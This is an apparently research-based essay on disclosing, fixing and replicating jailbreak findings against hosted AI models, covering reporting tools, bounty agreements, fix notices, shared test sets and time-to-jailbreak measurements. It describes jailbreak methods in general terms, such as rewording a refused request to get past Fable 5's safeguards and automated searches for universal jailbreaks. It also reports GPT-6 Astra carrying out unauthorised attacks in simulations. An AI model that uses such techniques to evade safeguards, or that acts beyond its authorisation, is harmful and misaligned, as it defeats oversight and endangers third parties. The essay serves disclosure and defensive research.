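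The group recommends that reports of flaws in a model's output include figures on how often the unwanted output appears. Without them, a replicator can't judge a later failure to reproduce the flaw. The group's members come from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, which receive such reports, and HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which would probably gain business if AI companies opened more bounties.

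Some of the same researchers have since built a reporting tool, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *FLARE-AI*. They first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers told the team that they need to know the model version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location, but most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text.

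FLARE-AI is an open-source website that produces one report for several recipients. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other fields appear. The form has 17 to 30 fields in total, six of them required. The site then creates a file that other programs can read and suggests organisations to send it to. Reporters can also download the file without sending it to anyone.

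The required fields identify the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, its impact and the time, and include a description. The system and the time are the most useful of these to a later replicator. Several optional fields would help just as much:

- session identifiers
- steps for reproducing the flaw
- statistical measures, which could include successes and attempts
- evidence files, each with a description
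- the location
- whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to.

A report can therefore be complete under FLARE-AI's rules and still lack what a second team needs to repeat the test. For a jailbreak, the reporter should also identify the judge and give the maximum number of attempts and the results of the harmless controls, even though the form has no separate fields for them.

The paper's sample report shows how easily a structured form can mislead. It describes extracting the hidden dimensions of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, but lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system. The only date shown is in September 2025, more than a year after OpenAI changed its API to stop the attack. The report is just an illustration, but a replicator who relied on its structured entries would test the wrong model.

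FLARE-AI can't yet replace separate reports. When the site opened on 1 July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) called it a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has helped researchers and software companies coordinate disclosure since 1988. CERT/CC's experts review the report and contact affected companies if they think it necessary, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Reporters should ask each recipient to confirm receipt, and keep the replies as evidence of the date.

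### Legal protection

Jailbreak tests often break a provider's usage rules because the researcher has to ask for things the rules forbid. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't.

A safe harbour for conventional flaws may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear how far the protection extends when a provider has excluded jailbreaks from its programme. HackerOne has tried to close this gap by adding a standard AI Research Safe Harbor to its older one for research on websites and software. The new safe harbour covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Each company decides whether to adopt it, so researchers can't assume that every programme on the platform includes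 it.

The conditions can also limit how much evidence researchers collect. Under OpenAI's 2024 terms, researchers who come across other people's data have to stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete all copies. They may have made only a few attempts by then, and they can't go back to make more.

Longpre and Appel point out that broad bans on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can discourage legitimate research. They want providers to promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the programme's rules. For replication, the promise would also have to cover account suspension, because a team that loses its account can't retest the system after the fix.

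A second team needs its own protection because it sends the same forbidden requests as the first, perhaps months later, and may not belong to any programme. The provider's promise to participants in a private bounty would not automatically apply to outsiders who repeat their work. A provider also cannot give permission to break the criminal law. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be illegal even when it is kept as evidence, so FLARE-AI directs people to the authorities and does not accept reports of it.

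### What a confidentiality agreement covers

Researchers must apply to join the jailbreak bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic and, once accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. Anthropic requires its express consent before a participant discloses any jailbreak outside the programme, even one it has already resolved.

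Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep a dangerous jailbreak secret until the provider has fixed it, but they object that the secrecy agreements have no end date. After the fix, they argue, secrecy protects the provider's reputation more than the public, and outsiders cannot see how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies respond. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company that the same jailbreak works on its model. In conventional security, researchers traditionally waited a few months before publishing and could privately tell other affected companies in the meantime.

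Both men have an interest in the outcome. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and has reported jailbreaks himself. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. The two propose paid, year-round programmes and a right to publish, which would benefit testers. But FAR.AI also needs access from some of the companies they criticise, and could lose it.

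Their case is strongest where they quote the agreements, because it doesn't depend on their own experience. Their suggestion that capable testers may already be staying away is weaker, because it relies on comments on the discussion site Hacker News. They also go too far in claiming that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving chemical or biological weapons. Those people can use Anthropic's email address, although this doesn't guarantee a reply, a fix date or permission to publish.

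Providers have good reasons for some secrecy. Keeping a flaw private can protect users until a fix is ready, as OpenAI (2025) explains in its policy on conventional flaws. If a jailbreak produces instructions for weapons, those instructions remain dangerous after the fix because people can use them without the model. This could justify keeping the harmful replies secret indefinitely, but not the fact that the jailbreak existed, how often it worked or when the provider fixed it.

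Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar limit. They would let NDAs cover harmful replies and full prompts permanently, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected companies. The public would learn much more than it does under the present terms, but a replicator can't rerun a test from a general description. A researcher who signs such an agreement should therefore ask for another exception that lets a named outsider examine the full record.

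### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's newest programme accepts jailbreak reports on less restrictive terms. Anthropic opened it on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, after the reported jailbreak of that model led the US government to suspend access to it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

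Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about those involving weapons because of government pressure, not because of the severity of the risk. The timing supports this view, but the kind of information a jailbreak produces may matter too. If a jailbroken model finds a software flaw, developers can repair it and make the model's reply much less useful to an attacker, whereas no such repair exists for chemical weapon instructions.

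Anthropic has also drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily an attacker could find the technique. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Anthropic can raise the calculated level at its discretion but can't lower it.

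Under this scale, publishing a technique can raise the finding's severity level. A public technique gets the full score for how easily attackers could find it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This makes sense as a measure of present danger, but it means that the severity level can change even if the hosted system doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell would have been severe then, but would get zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

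A replicator should not treat a lower severity level as evidence of a fix. The notice or paper needs to give the date of the assessment and the success rate separately. Publishing the scoring rules also lets outsiders challenge a provider's judgement, which they can't do when the provider keeps its rubric internal.

### Setting the embargo

An embargo needs an end date, or it works like an indefinite NDA. OpenAI aims to authorise publication of conventional flaws within 90 days, but under its 2024 terms researchers must wait for authorisation even if it takes longer. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI offers to agree on a timeline once it has fixed or sufficiently reduced the problem, but it sets no time limit.

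When Anthropic reports flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch, unless it finds a compelling security reason to do otherwise. It gives participants in its own jailbreak bounty no comparable date.

One argument for a shorter embargo on hosted systems is that the provider can apply a fix for all users at once, whereas a software company has to wait for customers to install an update. But a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may need a longer embargo, because it remains dangerous until the slowest company has responded. Longpre and Appel's coordination centre would set the period in such cases and handle requests to extend it. Without such a centre, the researcher and the providers can agree on a publication date that holds unless someone gives a specific reason for a delay.

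For later replication, the length of the embargo matters less than what happens during it. A provider could fix the weakness on the tenth day of a 90-day embargo, and the researchers would then spend 80 days unable to repeat the test or explain why it fails. Before sending the details, they should try to get written agreement on these points:

- The provider will tell them before it introduces a fix, if the danger allows, and give them the exact time afterwards.
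- They may repeat the original test once before the fix and once after it.
- A second team may see the record and run the test in confidence.
- They may publish the dates and success rates when the embargo ends, even if the prompts have to stay secret.

Giving researchers advance notice of a fix shouldn't delay it. If the provider has to act within hours, the researchers may not have time to test again, and will then have to rely on the attempts they made before reporting the weakness.

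Researchers who want to date their record with a cryptographic hash should publish the hash before they report. Anthropic asks participants in its security bounty not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it has given notice. A public post that links the hash to Anthropic could break this rule, so researchers can post the hash alone on a mailing list.

### Announcing the fix or keeping it silent

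One reason to announce a fix in open-source software is that users need to be told about the update. This reason doesn't apply to hosted systems, which the provider updates for everybody, so users who were never affected don't have to do anything.

People affected by a weakness may still need to act after the provider fixes it. For example, anyone who had recovered a password from a published log before the provider fixed the encrypted reasoning blocks could still use it afterwards. The password's owner could prevent this by changing it, if they knew about the problem. Business customers may also have to check whether a weakness affected their own products before the fix.

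A notice that gives the date of the fix also preserves the finding, because a replicator then knows that a failed test the day after is weak evidence against the original claim. Other researchers can compare the date with their monitoring data, and the public can see how long the provider took to fix the weakness.

The strongest reason for silence is that a fix may be incomplete, as Dropbox and Xint each found after an OpenAI repair. If OpenAI had described exactly what it blocked, attackers would have known better what to vary. A detailed notice can also expose other providers whose models have the same weakness.

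But these arguments count against publishing the technique, not the date of the fix. Attackers who already use a jailbreak will notice when it stops working, and others would learn from a dated notice only that some weakness existed. Naming the changed layer is riskier, because attackers who learn that a provider has only added a filter can infer that the model behind it is probably still vulnerable. A provider planning a deeper repair could reasonably announce the date at once and the layer later.

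Companies may also have reasons for silence that don't protect users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that written evidence of a known risk could help people who sue a developer for negligence. A company that fears this might prefer not to acknowledge a report. Public fix dates would also show which companies respond slowly. Neither concern justifies withholding the fix date from affected users and replicators.

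### CVE identifiers for hosted services

Conventional software has a widely used public record of flaws, called CVE. Each recorded flaw gets an identifier that researchers, companies and security tools can all use to refer to it. OpenAI has authority to issue these identifiers for its own products, but its policy excludes most weaknesses in its hosted models.

OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers to serious flaws in software it distributes, such as programs that customers install. It generally doesn't reserve them for flaws on its own servers, and its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks. This fits the traditional use of a CVE identifier, which lets customers check whether they need to update. The policy doesn't help researchers who are trying to reproduce a finding and need a permanent record of a fix that customers didn't have to install.

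For example, OpenAI fixed a data leak in ChatGPT on 20 February 2026, but a public account of it appeared only later. Until then, a researcher who had found the leak independently and could no longer reproduce it would have had no public record to consult. The later account gave the date of the fix, but OpenAI's CVE policy does not ensure that every flaw on its servers will have such an account.

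CERT/CC could fill part of this gap. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University, who advised the FLARE-AI team, says that CERT/CC can issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes for flaws reported through the tool. She is mainly concerned with weaknesses shared by many products, so it is unclear whether a jailbreak of one hosted model would qualify.

A CVE identifier alone would not be enough because, as Longpre and colleagues note, users often can't see the version of a hosted service. Instead of a version number, the entry would need to give the start and end dates of the weakness and the layer that the provider changed.

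### A model fix notice

A provider can record these details in a short notice without revealing how an attack works. Anthropic's public account of the Fable 5 jailbreak includes several of them, such as who reported it and which layer changed. Anthropic also tried the reported tasks on other models. Less capable models, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the one exploit demonstration. These comparisons help readers judge how dangerous the jailbreak was, but don't show how often it worked on Fable 5 before the fix, which is the figure a replicator would need.

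The table gives a model notice for an invented jailbreak.

| Entry | Example | Use for a later replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Report date | 3 March 2026, from an outside team | Shows whether the system changed before or after the report |
| Affected versions | Snapshot "model-a-2026-01-15", and the alias "model-a-latest" from 20 January; API only | Identifies the systems to which the finding applies |
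| Layer changed | Input filter; no change to the weights or hidden instructions | Explains why harmless monitoring probes may show no change |
| Fix date | Introduced from 12 March, 09:00 UTC; complete in all regions on 14 March, 17:00 UTC | Separates tests before, during and after the change |
| Original test | Rerun by the provider with the reporter's prompts and judge: 31 of 40 attempts succeeded before the fix, 0 of 40 after it | Confirms the weakness and gives a rate for comparison |
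| Withheld | Prompts until 1 June 2026, or until two other affected providers have fixed the weakness, but no later than 1 September; harmful replies permanently | Shows what is missing and when to ask for it |

The result of the original test is the most valuable entry. An announcement that the provider has "improved safeguards" doesn't confirm that the reported attack ever worked. If the provider couldn't reproduce the attack, the notice should give the number of attempts and the version tested, since testing an already changed system would prove little. Zero successes in 40 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9%, so the provider shouldn't describe the weakness as eliminated.

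The fix date needs a start and an end because providers may roll out a change gradually. In the example, a test on 13 March could reach either the old or the new filter, depending on the region. If the provider later finds that the fix was incomplete, it should add a dated correction and leave the original text in place. Otherwise, someone who reproduces the finding in April could wrongly conclude that the March notice was false from the start.

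The provider should keep the notice at a permanent address and give it a number that papers can cite. If the provider temporarily withholds which layer it changed, it can still publish the other entries and say when it will publish the missing one. The reporter should check the draft notice, particularly its description of the original test, and be free to publish any disagreement.

If the provider refuses to issue a notice, researchers can publish part of one themselves when the embargo ends. They know when they sent the report, which model name they used, and the times of their last successful attempt and first failed one. If 8 of 10 attempts succeeded on 11 March and none of 40 did on 15 March, they can't say which layer changed, but they can tell later replicators that the attack stopped working between those dates.

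## Sharing tests between research groups before and after a fix

Readers have to take a provider's fix notice on trust, just as they do researchers' descriptions of their own results. They would have better evidence if a second team repeated the test during the embargo, while the original system was still running. This is the simplest remedy for findings that nobody can repeat later, because it needs no new technology or access to old versions.

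### Repeating a test under the same embargo

A repeat test is most convincing if the second team doesn't know the original success rate and uses its own accounts and judge. The teams could proceed as follows:

1. The first team writes a protocol with the prompts, settings, number of attempts and definition of success. It publishes one hash of the protocol and another of its results, then gives the second team only the protocol.
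2. The second team follows the protocol from its own accounts and also sends the plain requests and harmless controls.
3. Each team scores its own replies. The teams then exchange unlabelled replies and score each other's.
4. The second team signs a statement of its attempts, successes, dates and any departures from the protocol. Both teams agree in advance to publish it when the embargo ends, even if the attack failed.

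Repeating a test before the fix is especially useful when the teams get different results. Suppose the attack succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts for the first team but only 6 of 40 for the second. While the old system is still running, they can exchange accounts and scripts to find out whether an account rule, a routing decision or a mistake explains the gap. After the fix, they would have no way to explain it. When OpenAI failed to reproduce Green's finding about encrypted reasoning, a second team that already had his scripts could have shown whether they worked for anyone else.

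Sending 40 requests takes little time, but a contract between two institutions can take weeks. Researchers can avoid most of this delay by finding a partner before they start testing. If the weakness could cause serious harm, they should report it at once and let the partner test in whatever time remains before the fix.

Each extra person who knows the prompts increases the risk of a leak. The first team can limit the damage by choosing the least dangerous requests that still demonstrate the weakness.

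Both teams need legal protection. If the first team has signed a bug bounty's confidentiality agreement, it should get written permission before involving other researchers.

Several recent projects included parts of this procedure. Panfilov and colleagues confirmed Green's flaw before the fix, but without an embargo or a shared protocol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its US counterpart CAISI assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3 in 2026. However, they worked together and tested an open-weight model that others can still examine.

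Before GPT-5.6 Sol launched, AISI reported jailbreaks to OpenAI over several rounds of testing. OpenAI says in the system card, its public account of its tests, that it worked to reproduce and mitigate each one. OpenAI had the original system and a reason to look closely, but the safeguards that had failed were its own. The card gives no success rates for these jailbreaks, so a later team would have nothing to compare its results with.

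### Test sets that stay private

Research groups can also share a collection of prompts, keep it private and run it on each new version of a model. AISI does this to measure scientific knowledge, using two private sets of over 280 open-ended questions each, one for chemistry and one for biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses them to compare models released from 2022 to 2025. The questions test knowledge rather than safeguards, but researchers could build a jailbreak set in the same way.

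Publishing such a set makes narrow fixes more likely. A provider can add every listed prompt to a filter or to its training data, and the success rate on the list will fall to almost zero even if a slightly different prompt still works. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers naturally start with the examples they have.

Keeping a test secret avoids this problem, but outsiders can't check whether the prompts were harmful, whether the judge was right, or whether someone replaced difficult prompts between versions. AISI reasonably withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but readers then have to trust its scores.

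Results from a provider's own private test set are even harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests with cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on new models, which is a sensible way to prevent old weaknesses from returning. But a higher score could come from stronger safeguards in general or from training against prompts much like those in the test, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how the test prompts relate to the training data.

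Research groups could give a shared set of test prompts to a custodian who doesn't work for any provider. The custodian would publish a hash of the set before each round, let an outside expert check a sample, and release old prompts once they are no longer dangerous. This would reveal any unannounced changes to the set.

A test set for hosted models can't be completely private, because testers have to send every prompt to the provider. A contract can forbid the provider from storing the prompts or training on them, but researchers can't easily check whether the provider complies. They can rely less on the contract by writing new prompts for each round of testing.

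### Testing a fix with fresh variants

Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could complete 10.0% of the tasks in the first campaign and 0% after further mitigations. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities, so it is unlikely that the attack failed only because the prompt confused the model.

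The fall to 0% applies to that one attack. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI mitigated the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Researchers can test whether a fix works more generally by drawing new prompts from a stated category. They define the category precisely enough for another team to decide whether a prompt belongs to it, generate prompts using a fixed rule, and test a random sample before reporting the weakness. After the fix, they retest the prompts they gave the provider and test a new random sample. They should try many prompts once each rather than a few prompts many times.

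Suppose 40 of 50 random variants succeeded before the fix, and the researchers gave the provider all 50. The table shows three possible results after the fix.

| Disclosed prompts | Fresh variants | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 succeed | 35 of 50 succeed | The fix blocks the disclosed prompts and little else |
| 0 of 50 succeed | 2 of 50 succeed | The fix covers most of the category |
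| 39 of 50 succeed | 38 of 50 succeed | There is no sign of a fix |

Fresh variants can also help confirm the original finding. If 35 of 50 succeed, the current system has the weakness, and the original claim becomes much more credible even though the published prompts no longer work. If almost all fail, the provider may have made a good fix, but the original finding remains unconfirmed. Even if only two of 50 succeed, the true success rate could be as high as about 13%.

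A category of prompts that includes only small changes in wording makes a narrow fix look general. But if researchers widen the category after their first prompts fail, they will probably find one that works and may wrongly call the fix incomplete. They should therefore publish a hash of the category's definition and the rule for generating prompts before the provider makes the fix.

Publishing a category of prompts does less damage to later tests than publishing a list of prompts, because a provider that blocks every prompt in the category has made the general fix the researchers wanted. But the category may also help attackers, so the researchers should keep it private at least until the embargo ends.

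### Measuring the effort to find a new weakness

Researchers can measure how long skilled testers take to find any working jailbreak, rather than retesting an old prompt. This is possible on the current system even if the original weakness is gone. The result shows whether the fix made the system harder to attack, though it doesn't confirm the old finding.

Xander Davies leads the AISI team that attacks models to test their safeguards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, published on 1 December, Davies (2025) said that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some providers and about five hours for those from others.

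AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covered by UKTN (2025), describes a comparison between providers in which experts attacked two recent models with requests about biological misuse. The experts had to find a universal jailbreak that produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI doesn't name the models, so nobody can use the experts' times to find a jailbreak as a baseline for a particular provider.

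The times also depend heavily on the kind of request. For one model, AISI's experts needed about five hours to obtain help with biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have put extra work into defending against biological misuse, so readers can infer little about the rest of the system from the time for that category.

AISI also compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took ten minutes to break the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to break the newer model's. They used a public attack on the older model but had to develop a new one for the newer model. The roughly 40-fold difference therefore partly reflects whether a ready-made attack still worked.

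The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. This doesn't show an improvement on the earlier five hours, because those requests concerned biology.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and luck is one reason. Suppose an expert has the same small chance of success every minute. For two equally strong systems, the probability that one search takes at least *r* times as long as the other is 2/(1 + *r*). A gap of at least tenfold, such as 30 minutes versus five hours, would then occur by chance about 18% of the time, and one at least as large as ten minutes versus seven hours about 5% of the time. If each of AISI's figures came from a single search, the difference between providers would be weak evidence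 that one system was safer. Using several testers for each system would make the comparison more reliable.

Differences in testers' skill are an even bigger problem. AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts, and experts improve with practice. OpenAI prefers to use the same outside testers across launches because they build on what they have learned. If a team needs five hours before a fix and three hours after it, the system may have become weaker or the team may have become better. To find out which, the provider could let a new team of similar experience test the fixed system, or the original team could repeat its search on a stored open-weight model.

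The non-profit FAR.AI measured cost instead of time in its leaderboard of July 2026. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes a search that combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones for each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as cybersecurity.

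FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks and found one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could say only that finding one on those models would cost more than $14,200.

The results for Grok 4.5 also show how much expertise matters. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks, about 6% of the attempts, while the expert-guided attacks included 385, or 77%. (The announcement describes 385 as the combined count, but its total of 448 is the sum of both.)

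AISI's success with GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with FAR.AI's failure. AISI tested the system before OpenAI had finished repairing it, and its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each request, which ordinary customers cannot do. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that its search doesn't work on the model, but weak evidence that a more skilled team would fail too.

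An automated search could solve part of this problem, because unchanged code would be equally capable in both tests. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Researchers could run such a program before and after a fix and compare how many queries it needs. But a provider could train its safeguards against a program it knows, so human testers would still have to look for attacks that the program misses.

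A useful report of testing effort should state the testers' experience, their access, the attacks they already knew and the exact result at which they stopped timing. It should also include failed searches. A team that gives up after 20 hours should record "more than 20 hours", because omitting the search would leave the strongest safeguards out of the average.

### Who controls the tests and the results

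Government institutes can get access that few outsiders have. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off individual protections during tests. With this access, testers can see which protection stops an attack, while customers see only the combined result. OpenAI also gave AISI its internal guidance on biological misuse. AISI chose its own attacks but tested whether replies violated OpenAI's policies, so OpenAI partly decided what counted as a failure.

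AISI shares its results with the company and can publish findings that the company would probably rather not see published. In September 2026 it released *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, with a technical report. AISI found that OpenAI's new model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two earlier models. It ran the tests with the model's cyber classifiers off, so customers can't repeat them under the same conditions.

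AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary, so either company could withdraw. Problems at AISI can also interrupt testing, as when it paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people. It was resuming most of its evaluations by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A provider could fix a weakness during such a pause, so researchers should not rely on one institute for every repeat test.

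Independent evaluators work under a wider range of conditions. FAR.AI chose the tests for its leaderboard and published results for named models, although it also does testing work for developers. Four private organisations with special access tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI for more than a month. OpenAI set them the goal of finding universal jailbreaks and said it had mitigated all their findings before launch, but it did not name them. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's summary of that work.

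The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In its published assessment, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular warns that the test left out the protections in the public product. The results show what the model can do, but they do not give a replicator a success rate for jailbreaks.

AI companies can also exchange findings with each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses, including jailbreaks. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks in confidence.

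This exchange lets one company check whether another's jailbreak also works on its own models. It helps companies fix shared weaknesses quickly, but outsiders can't see the collections or the results of any tests. Sharing is voluntary, so each company decides what the others learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the exchange. These figures would show whether the exchange is active, but not whether a particular finding was correct.

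| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who sees the raw results | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI with OpenAI | AISI, partly using OpenAI's definition of misuse | AISI, which shares its findings with OpenAI | Both, separately |
| Private testers of GPT-5.6 | The testers, within OpenAI's goal | The testers and OpenAI | OpenAI published the summary; the testers' rights depend on their contracts |
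| FAR.AI's leaderboard | FAR.AI | FAR.AI; providers can see the requests sent to them | FAR.AI |
| Frontier Model Forum | Each company for its own models | The company that runs the test and any members it informs | The Forum publishes general updates; companies decide about their own findings |

An institute that already has access is probably the best partner for a second test under embargo. It can start quickly, handle dangerous replies securely and publish a result without revealing the prompts. The original researchers should keep the right to publish their own success rates, so that the institute can't suppress a finding by staying silent.

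Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports, much like the coordination centre that Longpre and Appel want. Outside specialists would check the harmful replies, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each model's provider took to fix the problem. It could also arrange a second test before the fix when the danger is low enough.

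## Keeping the earlier system available for retesting

A second team can test a finding under embargo only if the first team finds a partner in time. Most people who want to check a finding hear about it after the fix, so they need retest access, which means controlled access to the hosted system as it was before. Only the provider has that system, so it has to save a copy before its engineers start the repair.

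### What a faithful copy contains

The provider would have to keep everything that could have affected the original replies: the weights, hidden instructions, filters, routing rules, API settings and the software that runs the model. Even the software can change a reply when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

Some layers of a system depend on other products. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a complete copy of Fable 5 has to include Opus 4.8. Nobody can keep the whole web unchanged, so researchers who test a model with web search need to save the pages it retrieved.

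After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the model's biology classifier so that it would block fewer harmless requests. A saved copy of the system labelled only "Fable 5" could therefore contain any of several sets of filters. The label needs a date and time. The best time to make the copy is when a report arrives.

If the provider keeps only the weights, a later team can still check parts of some findings.

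| Finding | What the weights alone could settle | What they could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT gave out training text | Whether the model does this, and how often | Whether the service let such requests through |
| Outsiders could measure the hidden dimensions of OpenAI's models | The true dimensions, which the shape of the final layer shows directly | Whether the API revealed enough to calculate them |
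| APIs accepted encrypted reasoning from other conversations | Nothing about the flaw | Everything about how the APIs handled the blocks |
| A reworded request got past Fable 5's safeguards | What the model would answer without a classifier | Whether the old classifier failed to block the request |

### From Codex to stored weights

In March 2023 OpenAI withdrew Codex, a code-writing model it had offered as a free beta since 2021. (OpenAI has since reused the name for other coding products.) Users got three days' notice, according to Willison (2023) in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*. After complaints, OpenAI promised to keep supporting the model for researchers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported.

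Researchers had to fill in a form to get the promised access, and OpenAI decided who received it. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* objected that nobody knew who counted as a researcher, how long a decision would take or how many people OpenAI would approve. Access would last only "for a limited period of time", which OpenAI did not specify. This was the most serious problem for replication, because a team planning to check a Codex study couldn't know whether the model would still be available when the team was ready.

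OpenAI kept at least one Codex model running. *Outage on code-davinci-002* (OpenAI, 2023) records a 15-minute fault in that model on 2 June, ten weeks after the announced closing date. A provider can therefore close a model to the public without switching it off, though the notice doesn't show who was using this one.

Under its current retirement policy, OpenAI could still withdraw a preview model like Codex with two weeks' notice. Other models get longer notice, but even that is of little use to someone who reads the finding a year later.

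In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to make past models available again but has not committed to doing so. The promise does not explicitly cover the filters or routing rules around the models. Outsiders cannot confirm that the weights still exist.

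Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the company's first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models limits research but says it does so because public access is costly and complex. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the promise as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but asked for practical ways to keep some access to earlier models.

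A researcher access programme could provide access to the earlier system, but any such programme would have the same conflict of interest as the Codex programme. Applicants who want to show that a safeguard failed need approval from the company responsible for it. A provider could reduce the conflict by publishing its approval criteria, deciding on applications within a fixed time and letting someone outside the company review refusals.

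### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

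The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last successful reply came at 9:57 pm and the first error at 9:59 pm. The system that Amazon tested had been available to the public for little more than three days.

Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. The company reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order, then shared it privately with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities.

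In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the researchers' report. The researchers had tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but complied when they reworded it. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work and that nobody had bypassed a safeguard.

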